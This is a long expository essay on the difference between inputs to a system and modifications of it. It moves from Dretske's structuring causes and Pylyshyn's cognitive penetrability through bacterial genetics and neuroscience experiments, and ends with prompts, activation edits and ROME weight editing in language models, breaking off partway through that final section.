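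The computer mouse can show this too. Suppose the cursor moves k times as far as the hand:

cursor distance = k × hand distance

The user opens the settings and drags a slider, which raises k from 1 to 2. The drag is an ordinary mouse movement that triggers the movement of the slider. It is also a structuring cause of every later cursor movement, because moving the hand 5 centimetres now moves the cursor 10 centimetres instead of 5.

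A lesson works in the same way. A teacher tells a class to leave by the back door when the fire bell rings, and the words trigger a few nods. When the bell rings a month later, it triggers the pupils' walk to the back door, and the teacher's words are among the structuring causes of that walk. Those words reached the pupils as sounds, like any other remark.

Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes cannot sort events into inputs to a process and modifications of it. Nearly everything an agent learns from arrives as input and then affects how the agent responds to other inputs. An event can be classified as a triggering or structuring cause only in relation to a specific effect.

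### How learning connects a state to a movement

Dretske wanted to explain what a person's reasons contribute to behaviour if brain events are enough to explain every movement of the body. He treats behaviour as the whole process in which an internal state C causes a movement M. When a pupil raises a hand to get the teacher's attention, the hand's going up is only the last part of the behaviour. Neuroscience explains how C triggers M, while the pupil's reasons explain why C causes M and not some other movement.

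His main example is a rat in a cage with a lever and a light. Even before training, some of the rat's internal states indicate the light, which means roughly that they reliably occur with it. (Ludwig reports a stricter definition, on which the light must be certain given the state and some fixed background conditions.) None of these states makes the rat press the lever yet. Eventually the rat happens to press it while the light is on and gets food. Pressing it in the dark brings nothing. Over many trials, a state that indicates the light comes to cause pressing.

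Dretske's account of what has happened has three steps:

1. C indicates that the light is on.
2. Because C indicates this, training connects C to pressing the lever.
3. C now has the function of indicating the light, so it represents the light, as a very simple belief would.

The third step is meant to allow for error. A state that merely indicates the light cannot be wrong, since it occurs only when the light is on. Once it has the function of indicating the light, it can fail to do so, just as a broken fuel gauge can read full when the tank is empty. Dretske treats desire similarly, describing a desire for food as the tendency for such connections to form when the movement brings food.

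Lockery and Stich compared Dretske's account with the neurobiology of the time and found that it fitted well. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, a touch makes the animal withdraw its gill. When experimenters paired activity in one touch-sensitive neuron with a shock to the tail, the gill response to that neuron grew stronger, while the response to an unpaired neuron did not. The experiment supports Dretske's account of the rat only by analogy, because the shock came whatever the slug did, whereas the rat's food depended on its pressing the lever.

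### Kim's objection

Jaegwon Kim discussed the theory in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010), first published in 1991. His wider work on mental causation relies on an exclusion principle. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes him as writing that a single event can have "at most one complete and independent causal explanation". Vicente (2002), in *The Dual Explanandum Strategy*, adds the usual exception for overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a victim at the same time and either alone would have been fatal.

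Dretske's account seems to satisfy the principle, because neuroscience explains the movement and reasons explain why C causes it. But the forming of a connection between C and M is also a physical event with physical causes. Ludwig, citing Kim for the general form of the problem, objects that neurophysiology can explain the structuring as well as the triggering. In the rat, chemical changes strengthened the connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* notes that, even during learning, brain states seem to respond only to one another's local features. If so, what C indicates about the outside world would make no difference.

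Dretske could reply that it does make a difference, in the sense that the result would have been different without it. If the experimenter had given food only when a tone sounded, a state that indicated the tone would have come to cause the pressing. The training had its effect through the chemical changes, and in a structural causal model a cause that works through intermediate steps is still a cause. The encyclopedia points out that this reply is only as good as the theory that explains causal relevance by what would have happened otherwise.

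Ludwig's solution is to deny that the explanations compete. A computer stays on a desk because the desk is solid, and also because of electrostatic forces where the two surfaces meet. Both explanations are correct, because the desk's microstructure explains its solidity and the forces at its surface. Reasons might depend on neurophysiology in a similar way, though Ludwig says that how they do so still has to be worked out. In *On Kim's exclusion principle*, Campbell and Moore (2009) consider the standard attempts to show that the two explanations explain different things, and conclude that none entirely succeeds. They also argue that Kim can keep his principle only if he gives up his criticism of nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them.

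### Whether meaning does the structuring

In *The structuring causes of behavior*, Hofmann and Schulte (2014) accept that behaviour has structuring causes but argue, in three stages, that meanings are not among them.

The first objection is that Dretske has to divide meanings too finely. Lockery and Stich give the example of monarch butterflies, which store a foul-tasting substance from the plants they eat. A bird that has eaten a few learns to avoid them, and then also avoids the occasional monarch that has stored none of the substance and viceroys, a harmless species that looks the same. The bird learned only from the foul-tasting monarchs, so by Dretske's rule its internal state represents foul-tasting monarchs and nothing else. Similarly, if a rat gets food only some of the times it presses the lever with the light on, its state would represent only the flashes that led to food, even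 though the rat cannot distinguish them from the others.

The next objection is that C acquires its meaning too late to explain its connection to the lever. In Dretske's three steps, C represents the light only after training has made that connection, so the explanation must be that C indicated the light beforehand. Ludwig had made the same point. Dretske replied that what a state represents is still useful in an explanation because it points to the earlier fact that was the cause. Ludwig answered that it would be simpler to cite the earlier fact.

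Finally, Hofmann and Schulte argue that the real cause is that C and the light occurred together, not that C indicated the light. If C had had no reliable connection with the light but had, by luck, occurred with it on every training trial, the rat would presumably have learned just the same.

This last argument damages a theory of how reasons cause behaviour, but lessons can still be structuring causes. The rat was trained on particular occasions when it saw a light, pressed a lever and got food, and those occasions shaped its later responses whether or not C meant anything.

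Human behaviour raises a further difficulty, because one belief can lead to many different actions. In Ludwig's example, someone who believes they have been insulted may do nothing, return the insult, hit the other person or plan that person's downfall, depending on what else they believe and want. Training that connected the belief to one of these responses would not explain the others. Dretske could say that learning gives a belief a role in combination with other states, but Ludwig doubts that simple reward could produce such a role. *Metaphysical worries*, which is sympathetic to Dretske, concedes that his account is largely undeveloped on this point.

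Ludwig also imagines a person who came into existence five minutes ago and so has no history of learning. We would still explain what this person did by citing their reasons. A related worry in the encyclopedia is that Dretske makes reasons relevant to what happened during learning, whereas we usually think they matter at the time of acting. Carrie Figdor replies in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) that one can extend Dretske's approach to cover what causes single actions.

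### Pylyshyn's functional architecture

Structuring causes vary widely. *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay* gives the example of a driver who stops automatically at a yellow light, partly because of driving lessons years earlier. A passenger could also decide now to get out at the next yellow light, and that decision would structure the response to the light just as the lessons did. A brain operation could also change how someone responds to traffic lights. The candidate answer needs a way to identify the cases where the mechanism itself has changed.

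In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn compared the mind to a computer, which has basic operations that every program must use. The mind's equivalent of these operations is its functional architecture. Beliefs and goals correspond to data and programs, and they use the architecture without changing it. In the terms used for the thermostat, the architecture is F and θ, while beliefs and goals are part of the state.

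Pylyshyn used the influence of beliefs and goals to test what belongs to the architecture. A mental function is cognitively penetrable if it changes with a person's beliefs and goals in a way that makes sense given their content. Otherwise it is cognitively impenetrable, which he took to be a mark of the architecture. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal after people measure them and are convinced that they are equal.

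The condition about content is essential. Worry about an exam might bring on a migraine that makes a person see flickering lights. A belief has then altered what the person sees, but flickering lights have no logical connection with an exam, so this does not show that vision is penetrable.

Pylyshyn used the criterion in a debate about mental images. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had asked people to memorise a map of an island and then imagine moving from one landmark to another. People took longer when the landmarks were farther apart on the map, which might suggest that the brain stores images in something like a space that takes time to cross. Pylyshyn suspected that people were imitating what they knew about real movement. When he changed the task, for example by asking people to imagine a light going out at one place and coming on at another, distance no longer affected the time. He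 concluded that the original result reflected people's knowledge and the instructions, and so did not reveal the architecture.

His criterion also gives a test for whether a change came about through a person's beliefs and goals, which is to vary the meaning of an influence while keeping its physical form similar, and then vary the form while keeping the meaning. A walker who hears that there is a bull in the field will turn back, and will do the same after reading it on a sign or hearing it in another language they know. A walker who hears "There is no bull in the field" will carry on, although the sentence sounds much the same. The response depends on the meaning, so it came about through what the walker believes and wants. If it had depended on the physical form regardless of meaning, it would need another explanation.

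This gives the line between program and data a basis that computability theory alone could not provide. But it applies only to things with beliefs and goals, which excludes the thermostat and presumably the bacterium. It also requires some knowledge of what an agent wants, to judge whether a change makes sense given its goals, but not knowledge of whether the agent welcomes the change.

### Practice, drugs and persuasion

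Practice can greatly improve perception. In 1991 Avi Karni and Dov Sagi trained people to detect a small group of lines tilted differently from those around it. The improvement was largely confined to the trained part of the visual field, and even to the trained eye. Telling an untrained person about the lines would not produce this skill, so practice appears to have changed the architecture. Later experiments found that some training schedules allow such learning to spread to other parts of the visual field, which makes it less clear where in the brain the change occurs.

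Some apparent changes in perception come from learning where to look. Professionals take a long time to learn to sort day-old chicks by sex. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar gave beginners brief instructions about which part of the chick to examine and what shape to look for. The beginners then did about as well as a group of experts on a set of photographs. The instructions worked because the beginners understood them, so this improvement does not require a change in architecture.

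Drugs mostly work regardless of what people believe about them. Caffeine in a cup labelled "decaffeinated" can still keep somebody awake. But a painkiller tends to work better when a doctor gives it in full view than when a hidden pump delivers the same dose. Part of the relief therefore depends on what the patient expects, and the effect matches the expectation, since expecting less pain leads to feeling less. One injection can act chemically on the architecture and also affect the patient's beliefs, because the patient sees the needle.

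An argument that persuades somebody changes their beliefs through its content. Repetition can also make a claim more convincing. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues had students rate the truth of statements in three sessions, and the students gave higher ratings to those they had seen before. Hearing a claim again from the same source gives little reason to believe it, so repetition does not persuade through content as an argument does. But repetition need not change the architecture either, because it works through an existing tendency to find familiar statements more credible.

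| Influence | Change follows from the meaning | Architecture changes |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | yes | no |
| Repetition of a claim | mostly not | no |
| Long perceptual practice | mostly not | apparently |
| Chemical action of a drug | no | yes, at least for a time |

The candidate answer would count perceptual practice as intake, because the change happens through the agent's own working, and would count an unwanted drug as an intrusion. Pylyshyn's criterion puts both in the same category. As far as the architecture is concerned, it also groups argument with propaganda that works by repetition, although many people would object more to the propaganda because it changes minds without giving reasons.

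### The dispute over perception

The boundary of the architecture depends on how far beliefs can influence perception. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), Pylyshyn argued that an early stage of vision is impenetrable, meaning that beliefs cannot influence it directly. On his view, beliefs affect where people direct their attention before that stage and how they judge what they see after it.

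Many experiments seemed to show otherwise. In one, by Mukul Bhalla and Dennis Proffitt (1999), people wearing heavy backpacks judged hills to be steeper than people without backpacks did. Frank Durgin and colleagues (2009) suspected that the participants had guessed the purpose of the backpack and adjusted their answers. When the researchers told some people that the backpack held equipment for recording muscle activity, the effect disappeared.

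Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl (2016) reviewed this research in *Cognition does not affect perception* and found no convincing case of penetration. One of their methods uses the fact that a real distortion of vision should also distort whatever people use to report it. In an earlier study, people holding a wide rod judged a doorway-like gap to be narrower, showing its width with a measuring tape. Firestone and Scholl replaced the tape with a second gap that people could adjust. If the rod really made gaps look narrower, both gaps would look narrower and the errors would cancel out. The effect remained, which suggests it came from people's judgements.

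Colour provides stronger evidence for penetration. Thorsten Hansen and colleagues (2006) asked people to adjust a picture of a banana until it looked grey, and people made it slightly blue, as if to cancel out a yellow tinge they expected to see. If they did see this tinge, a slightly blue banana should look more like a grey disc than like an equally blue disc. J. J. Valenti and Firestone (2019) showed people groups of three such objects and asked which one had a different colour, but the answers did not fit this prediction. Other researchers still regard the colour effects as genuine. Some also object that Pylyshyn's position looks strong partly because it leaves out attention, one of the main ways knowledge affects what people see.

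Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich (2006) argued that experience can change early vision slowly, even if beliefs cannot change it at once. They cited studies in which the strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion varied between societies. One explanation was that people who grow up among buildings with straight edges and square corners learn to see the arrowheads as corners. Dorsa Amir and Firestone (2025) dispute this in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?*, arguing that the cross-cultural data are inconsistent and that the illusion also occurs in other animals, in touch, and in people born blind. But even if McCauley and Henrich are right, the buildings would have shaped people's vision without giving them any reason to see the lines as unequal. The buildings would be structuring causes in Dretske's sense, and Pylyshyn's criterion would still assign the change to the architecture.

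## Mutagens, lesions and other changes to living systems

Pylyshyn's criterion applies only to things with beliefs and goals, so we cannot use it to tell whether something has fed a bacterium or altered it. Biologists routinely have to decide this in the laboratory, and two classic experiments show how.

### Whether a virus makes bacteria resistant

When somebody adds a virus to a cloudy culture of bacteria, the liquid clears within hours as the virus destroys the cells. It often turns cloudy again because a few bacteria have survived and multiplied. Their descendants usually resist the virus too, even after many generations without it. Félix d'Hérelle and others believed that the virus induced this resistance by acting on the bacteria. Macfarlane Burnet was among those who believed that a few bacteria had already mutated, and that the virus merely killed the rest.

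Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, pointed out that testing the survivors again could not distinguish between the two theories, since both predict that the survivors and their offspring will be resistant. They instead measured how much the number of survivors varied between cultures.

If contact with the virus gives every bacterium the same small chance of becoming resistant, the survivors are a random sample. Their numbers in similar cultures should then follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. But if resistance comes from mutation, it can arise at any time while the culture is growing, and the mutant passes it on. A mutant that arises ten doublings before growth ends will leave 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that arises two doublings before the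 end will leave four. Most cultures should therefore contain few or no resistant bacteria, and an occasional culture should contain a great many.

In an introduction to a 2001 edition of Luria and Delbrück's paper, Robert Robbins gives an example with 64 bacteria, 12 of which are resistant. If somebody mixes all 64 and divides them at random into eight groups of eight, the groups might contain 3, 2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2 resistant bacteria. The mean is 1.5 and the variance 1.25. If each group instead contains the descendants of one ancestor, the numbers might be 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is still 1.5, but the variance is 7.75.

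Luria started each culture of *Escherichia coli* with only 50 to 500 bacteria, so that it was unlikely to contain a resistant one at the start. When the cultures were fully grown, he spread bacteria from each on a plate covered with virus and counted the colonies that appeared. He also took repeated samples from a single culture to check that the counting method itself did not cause large variations.

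| What Luria counted | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| 10 samples from another culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| 20 separate cultures | 11.35 | 694 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

In the experiment with 20 cultures, 11 plates had no resistant colonies and one had 107. The mutation theory predicts such uneven counts, although the variance was usually even larger than Luria and Delbrück had calculated. They attributed part of the excess to unusually early mutations.

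The 87 cultures also gave an estimate of the mutation rate. If the average number of mutations per culture is m, the proportion of cultures with none should be e⁻ᵐ. Luria found no resistant bacteria in 29 of the 87, or one third, so m is about 1.1. Each culture had about 240 million bacteria, so the rate is roughly one mutation in 300 million divisions.

In 2017, Holmes and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that the results favour mutation over induced resistance alone, but found that they do not rule out a mixture of the two. Biologists still use the method, now called the fluctuation test, usually alongside other evidence. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* combines it with two other methods to show that certain mutants arose before the bacteria began to starve.

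Whether the virus counts as an input or a modification depends on whether the process is the whole culture or a single bacterium. The virus killed most of the original culture, but the culture that grew back could withstand it. Somebody who treated the whole flask as the process would conclude that the virus had changed the flask's response function. On the mutation theory, however, the virus changed which bacteria were in the flask without altering any of the survivors.

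### Feeding a bacterium or repairing its gene

The Ames test, which the biochemist Bruce Ames developed in the 1970s, checks whether a chemical causes mutations. It uses strains of *Salmonella* that cannot make histidine, an amino acid they need to grow, because one of their genes is mutated. A further mutation can restore their ability to make it.

The experimenter puts many millions of these bacteria on a plate with the chemical and a trace of histidine. They divide a few times, forming a thin layer called the background lawn, and stop when the histidine runs out. Only bacteria that have regained the ability to make histidine go on dividing and form visible colonies. If plates with the chemical have clearly more colonies than plates without it, the chemical has probably caused mutations. OECD's *Test No. 471*, the international guideline for the test, requires at least five strains and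 five concentrations. It also requires tests with and without added enzymes, because the body can turn some harmless chemicals into mutagens.

The test can give a misleading result if the chemical contains histidine. *Safety evaluation of the food enzyme β‐galactosidase* reports that a dose of 35,000 micrograms per plate increased the number of colonies in four strains of *Salmonella*. But the background bacteria also grew faster, which the evaluators attributed to free amino acids in the enzyme preparation.

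The extra colonies in such a case may be genuine mutants, even though the substance has only fed the bacteria. Every division carries a small risk of a spontaneous mutation. If extra histidine allows the background bacteria one more doubling, they will go through about twice as many divisions and produce about twice as many mutants, with no change in the mutation rate per division. *Safety evaluation of arabinase (arabinan endo‐1,5‐α‐L‐arabinanase) from Aspergillus tubingensis* attributes increases of twofold or more to this effect.

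Toxicologists have several ways to tell whether a substance caused mutations in the bacteria or only fed them. They can look for a thicker background lawn, which suggests feeding. *Safety evaluation of the food enzyme endo‐polygalacturonase* found one at 8,718 micrograms per plate, the dose at which the number of colonies rose in a preliminary study. They can also add the same amount of histidine to the control plates, as *Mutagenicity of Chinese traditional medicine Semen Armeniacae amarum* did in a study of bitter apricot kernels. Or they can expose the bacteria to the substance and then wash it off before letting colonies grow. *Safety assessment of glutaminase from Aspergillus niger* describes this "treat-and-wash" method as a valid way to avoid false positives from amino acids.

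### Removing the cause and varying the input

Washing the bacteria might be called a removal test, in which the experimenter takes away the suspected cause, waits, and checks whether the change remains. Bacteria that grew only because of added histidine will stop growing once it is gone, while bacteria with a repaired gene will keep growing, as will their descendants.

The other test probes the response function by comparing responses to a range of inputs, as with the thermostat. The original strain and the mutant look the same on a plate with plenty of histidine but differ on a plate without it.

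| | With histidine | Without histidine |
|---|---|---|
| Original strain | grows | does not grow |
| After the repairing mutation | grows | grows |

Luria and Delbrück used both tests on their resistant bacteria. The bacteria stayed resistant in cultures without the virus. They remained sensitive to several other viruses, fermented common sugars, and divided at the same rate as the original strain. Some formed smaller colonies, but otherwise the change seemed narrow.

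When testing by removing the cause, the experimenter must wait long enough afterward, because a bacterium may still have some histidine inside it. Comparing responses is fair only if both systems start in the same state, which also mattered for the thermostat with a gap.

### An inherited state with no change in DNA

*E. coli* has a set of genes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk. A protein called a repressor normally keeps these genes switched off. One of the genes makes permease, which brings lactose into the cell. Experimenters often use TMG, a chemical that resembles lactose but that the cell cannot digest. TMG disables the repressor, so the cell makes permease, which brings in more TMG, which keeps the repressor disabled.

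Novick and Weiner (1957), in *Enzyme Induction as an All-or-None Phenomenon*, studied cells at an intermediate "maintenance" concentration of TMG. Cells that already have permease take in enough TMG to stay on, while those without it take in too little and mostly stay off. *Heritable Change Caused by Transient Transcription Errors* (Gordon, Satory and colleagues, 2013) reports that the two states lasted for more than 180 generations. A dividing cell passes on its state by sharing its proteins between its daughters, so a daughter of an "on" cell starts with permease.

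In *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli* (2004), Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues measured the effect in single cells. They added a gene that made cells glow green when the lactose genes were on, grew the cells for 20 hours at various concentrations of TMG, and examined about 1,000 from each population. Without glucose, cells that were initially off turned on only above 30 micromolar, while cells that were initially on turned off only below 3 micromolar. Between these concentrations, a cell's history determined its state, and "on" cells glowed more than a hundred times as brightly as "off" cells.

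Suppose a cell spends a day in 40 micromolar TMG and then moves to 10. It and its descendants stay on. The effect remains after the higher dose ends, so by the removal test the dose seems to be a modification. If the experimenter removes all the TMG, however, the cells switch off, and by the same test TMG seems to be an input. The result depends on whether the experimenter counts only the extra TMG or all of it as the cause.

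Comparing cells' responses gives a clearer answer if the comparison accounts for their history. At 10 micromolar TMG, an "on" cell and an "off" cell behave differently. But if both spend long enough at 40 micromolar, or with no TMG, they will behave alike from then on, because they follow the same rule and differed only in their state. The order of two inputs can also matter. *Bistability of the lac Operon During Growth of Escherichia coli* describes cells that made almost no digestive enzyme when they received TMG and glucose together, but made it for up to 130 generations when they received TMG 15 minutes before glucose.

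A mutation that disables the repressor also makes cells glow. Gordon, Halliday and colleagues (2009) compared the two causes in *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network*. At a maintenance concentration of 6 micromolar, about 0.3 per cent of cells that were initially off were on after 42 hours, roughly 1,000 times the frequency of mutants. They counted the mutants by growing cells on a sugar compound that does not switch the genes on, so only cells whose genes were permanently on could use it as food.

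Gordon and colleagues also changed the two frequencies separately. Removing two proteins that help correct errors in copying DNA into RNA made switching 55 times as common, without a similar rise in mutation. When they disabled a DNA repair system, mutation became almost 12 times as common, but switching did not. An RNA error is short-lived, but it can leave a cell briefly short of working repressor, and the feedback through permease then keeps the genes on.

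Whether the cell can hold two states depends on its mechanism. Ozbudak and colleagues inserted extra pieces of DNA that bound some of the repressor. In the strain with about 25 copies, full expression of the genes was only 5 times their lowest level, compared with 170 times in normal cells. These cells brightened gradually as TMG increased, and their brightness no longer depended on their history.

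### A bacterium that stores pieces of viruses

The bacterial defence system CRISPR does change DNA, but as part of the cell's normal working. When a cell survives an encounter with a virus, its enzymes may insert a short piece of the virus's DNA into a particular part of the cell's genome. The cell later copies this piece into RNA, which guides a cutting enzyme to any DNA with a matching sequence. If the same virus returns, the enzyme cuts up the virus's DNA.

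In 2007, Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues demonstrated this in *Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium used to make yoghurt. They exposed it to viruses and isolated nine resistant strains, each of which had gained one to four new pieces of viral DNA. When they deleted such pieces from a resistant strain, it became vulnerable again.

By both tests, the virus has modified the cell. The change remains after the virus has gone, the cell's descendants inherit it, and it alters how they respond to that virus. But the cell made the change itself, using enzymes whose function is to make such changes. Under the candidate answer, changes produced by the agent's own working are an exception, so the new immunity would count as intake.

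The mechanism can also be described as unchanged. The cell still follows the rule "cut any DNA that matches the stored list", and the encounter has added an item to the list. Under this description, the list is data, even though the cell stores it in the same molecule as its genes. A biologist therefore cannot assume that every change to DNA changes the mechanism, just as an inherited change need not involve DNA.

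CRISPR produces resistance on contact with a virus, so it could have confounded the fluctuation test. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that the strain Luria and Delbrück used happened to lack a working CRISPR system. They cite estimates that only about half of bacteria have one, and suggest that the results would have been less clear in a strain with a working system.

### How a virus enters and takes over

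The boundary question about viruses and nutrients is hard partly because some viruses attach to the receptors that cells use to take in nutrients. Some common-cold viruses enter human cells by attaching to the LDL receptor, which the cells use to take in cholesterol. The virus in Luria and Delbrück's experiments, now called T1, attaches to a protein that *E. coli* uses to take in iron.

Luria and Delbrück's resistant bacteria no longer bound the virus, and Greenspan and Kukan infer that most had probably lost or altered the receptor. A lasting change to the mechanism protected the cell from a virus that would have arrived through a normal route of intake and killed it.

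The cell itself carries out much of an influenza infection. After the virus binds to the cell's surface, the membrane folds inwards and encloses it in a small bubble. The cell makes the bubble acidic, as it does with much of what it takes in. The acid causes a protein on the virus to change shape and fuse the virus's outer layer with the wall of the bubble, which releases the viral genes into the cell. The cell's ribosomes then build viral proteins from copies of those genes.

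With poliovirus, it is easier to say when the cell's mechanism changes. The ribosomes first read the viral RNA much as they would read the cell's own. One of the resulting proteins is an enzyme that cuts eIF4G, a protein that ribosomes need to start reading most of the cell's messenger RNAs. Ribosomes can read the viral RNA without intact eIF4G. Within a few hours, the cell largely stops making its own proteins and makes viral ones.

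Poliovirus relies on the cell's existing machinery for every step up to the cutting of eIF4G, so the clause about the agent's own working does not clearly separate it from CRISPR. A more specific criterion would be where the instructions for the change came from. The cell's own genes encode the enzymes that insert pieces of DNA in CRISPR, whereas the virus's genes encode the enzyme that cuts eIF4G.

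This criterion has awkward results too. In 1944, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that DNA from one type of the bacterium pneumococcus could permanently change the surface of another type. The bacteria took up the DNA and began to make a capsule, which helps them survive inside an animal. The instructions came from outside, so this would count as an intrusion, even though the bacteria have their own machinery for taking up DNA and can benefit from it.

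### Moving dots, electrodes and lesions

Experiments on motion perception have compared sensory input, direct stimulation and damage in one part of the brain. William Newsome and colleagues trained monkeys to report which way a field of dots was moving. Some dots moved together while the rest moved at random, and the researchers made the task harder by reducing the proportion that moved together. Neurons in a visual area called MT respond to this kind of movement, and neighbouring neurons tend to respond most strongly to the same direction.

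In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and Newsome passed small electric currents into groups of these neurons while monkeys watched the dots. The monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often, much as if more dots had been moving that way. Two years earlier, Newsome and Edmond Paré had injected MT with a chemical that kills neurons. Afterwards, the monkeys needed many more dots moving together to judge the direction, but could judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes about as well as before.

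A simple model shows how the two interventions differ. Let c be the percentage of dots moving right, with negative values for dots moving left, and let

P(monkey chooses right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(kc + s))

Here k measures sensitivity to motion and s is a bias towards the right. Suppose that k is normally 0.2 and s is 0. Stimulation adds 2 to s, while a lesion reduces k to 0.05. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

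| Dots moving together | Normal | Stimulation | Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent left | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| none | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 10 per cent right | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

In the model, stimulation has the same effect as an extra 10 per cent of dots moving right. It resembles an additive fault, whereas the lesion resembles a multiplicative one. When no dots move coherently, the lesion does not affect the choice, so an experimenter would have to vary the input to detect the lesion. In real experiments, however, Chieko Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome found in 1993 that stronger currents could also make monkeys less accurate.

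Under the removal test, stimulation belongs with sensory input because its effect on the monkey's choices mostly ends when the current stops. In a causal model, however, the current counts as replacing the neurons' equations, regardless of how long the change lasts.

Cooling part of the brain produces the same conflict. In 1970, Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander cooled the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember for a few seconds where food was. The monkeys made more mistakes while the tissue was cold and recovered when it warmed up. The cooling temporarily disabled part of the mechanism, much as a lesion would, but it would count as an input under the removal test.

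Optical stimulation usually combines a lasting modification with a brief input. Most neurons do not respond to light, so experimenters first give them a gene for a light-sensitive protein, often using a modified virus. The gene changes the neurons' response function, but the change may not be apparent until light reaches them.

Brief stimulation can also have lasting effects because the brain can learn from it. In 2013, Steve Ramirez and colleagues put a light-sensitive protein in neurons that had been active while mice explored a box. They later shocked the mice in a different box while reactivating those neurons with light. When the mice returned to the original box, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there.

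### Experience and short-lived changes in synapses

Learning makes it hard to treat the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, as a fixed parameter. Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo found in 1973 that trains of electrical pulses, each lasting no more than about 15 seconds, could strengthen the response of neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. In 15 of 18 anaesthetised rabbits, the response stayed stronger for between 30 minutes and 10 hours.

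Ordinary experience changes synapses as well. In 2009, Tonghui Xu and colleagues watched the brains of mice learning to reach for seeds. Within an hour of training, new spines, the small projections where many synapses form, had appeared on neurons in the area that controls movement. In Dretske's terms, such training is a structuring cause of the mouse's later movements. If synapses are part of the mechanism, almost any experience an animal remembers has modified it, and the removal test cannot distinguish training from a lesion.

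Some synaptic changes last only seconds. Researchers have traditionally explained working memory, which keeps a telephone number in mind while someone dials it, by neurons that continue to fire. Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed in 2008 that synapses could hold the information while the neurons are mostly quiet. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up at its synapses, and for a short time each further signal releases more of the chemical that carries it across. In their model, u is the fraction of the available chemical that a signal releases. Between signals, u returns to its resting value U:

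u(t) = U + (u₀ − U)e^(−t/τ)

The model uses a baseline of U = 0.2 and a time constant of τ = 1.5 seconds. If a burst of firing raises u to 0.8, it will fall to about 0.51 after one second and 0.22 after five. Before the trace fades, a general signal to the whole network can make the neurons with strengthened synapses fire together, which restores both the memory and the trace.

Later experiments gave some support to this idea. In 2016, Nathan Rose and colleagues asked people to remember two items and then told them which one they would need first. Signs of the other item in recordings of brain activity fell to the baseline level, but a magnetic pulse to the brain briefly brought them back if the person might still need that item. Michael Wolff and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2017 when they flashed an irrelevant picture. In 2021, however, Joao Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed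 recordings from experiments with such pictures and found that the supposedly silent memories had been present in the electrical activity all along. The recordings therefore do not settle whether synapses alone can hold a memory, and continued firing may partly or entirely maintain it.

If the synaptic theory is right, the same synapse can contain both a parameter and part of the brain's state. Its usual strength changes over hours or years, while u changes within seconds. When a signal crosses in a few milliseconds, u is effectively constant and helps determine the rule the next neuron follows, but when a person is trying to remember a telephone number, u is part of their memory of the number.

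## Prompts, activation edits and weight edits in language models

A language model is much easier to inspect than a brain, where neuroscientists still disagree about which quantities hold a memory for a few seconds. Engineers can read every number in the model, and they know which were set by training and which the model has just computed from the text. They can also change any of these numbers and leave the rest alone.

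A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its output can be written as

y = f(W, C, q)

where W stands for the weights, C for the context and q for the query, the question that the model has to answer. If C is "Reply in Italian" and q is "What is the capital of Italy?", the most probable answer should be "Roma". Without C, it should be "Rome".

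Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. If h stands for the activations of all the tokens at one layer, the calculation has two stages:

h = f₁(W, C, q)

y = f₂(W, h)

In the thermostat notation, C and q are input, h is part of the state, and W corresponds to the parameters θ.

An engineer can alter the output by changing any of these. A prompt adds text to C. A learned prefix also goes in front of the text but consists of vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) describes how to train these vectors while the weights stay frozen. An activation edit changes h directly, and a weight edit changes W.

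| Operation | What it changes | What remains after removal | Other queries affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | C, with ordinary text | nothing in the model | those that follow it in the same context |
| Learned prefix | C, with vectors that need not match any word | nothing in the model | those that the engineer puts it in front of |
| Activation edit | h | nothing in the model | those that the model processes while the edit is on |
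| Weight edit | W | the change lasts until somebody reverses it | potentially all, in every conversation |

The first three can still have a lasting effect through the text the model has already written. If an activation edit makes a model write an angry paragraph, the paragraph stays in the context after the edit ends and influences what the model writes next.

### Changing one fact in the weights

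One of the best-known weight edits is ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which later applied it to another kind of network, explains the procedure. ROME treats one matrix of weights, M, as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. Suppose somebody wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The key k* is the vector that reaches the matrix when the model processes the last token of "Eiffel Tower". ROME searches for a value v* that would make the model output "Rome", and then adds a matrix Δ to the weights so that

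(M + Δ)k* ≈ v*

The matrix Δ has rank one, which means that it is the product of a column u and a row rᵀ. For any other key k, the edit therefore changes the result by

Δk = u(rᵀk)

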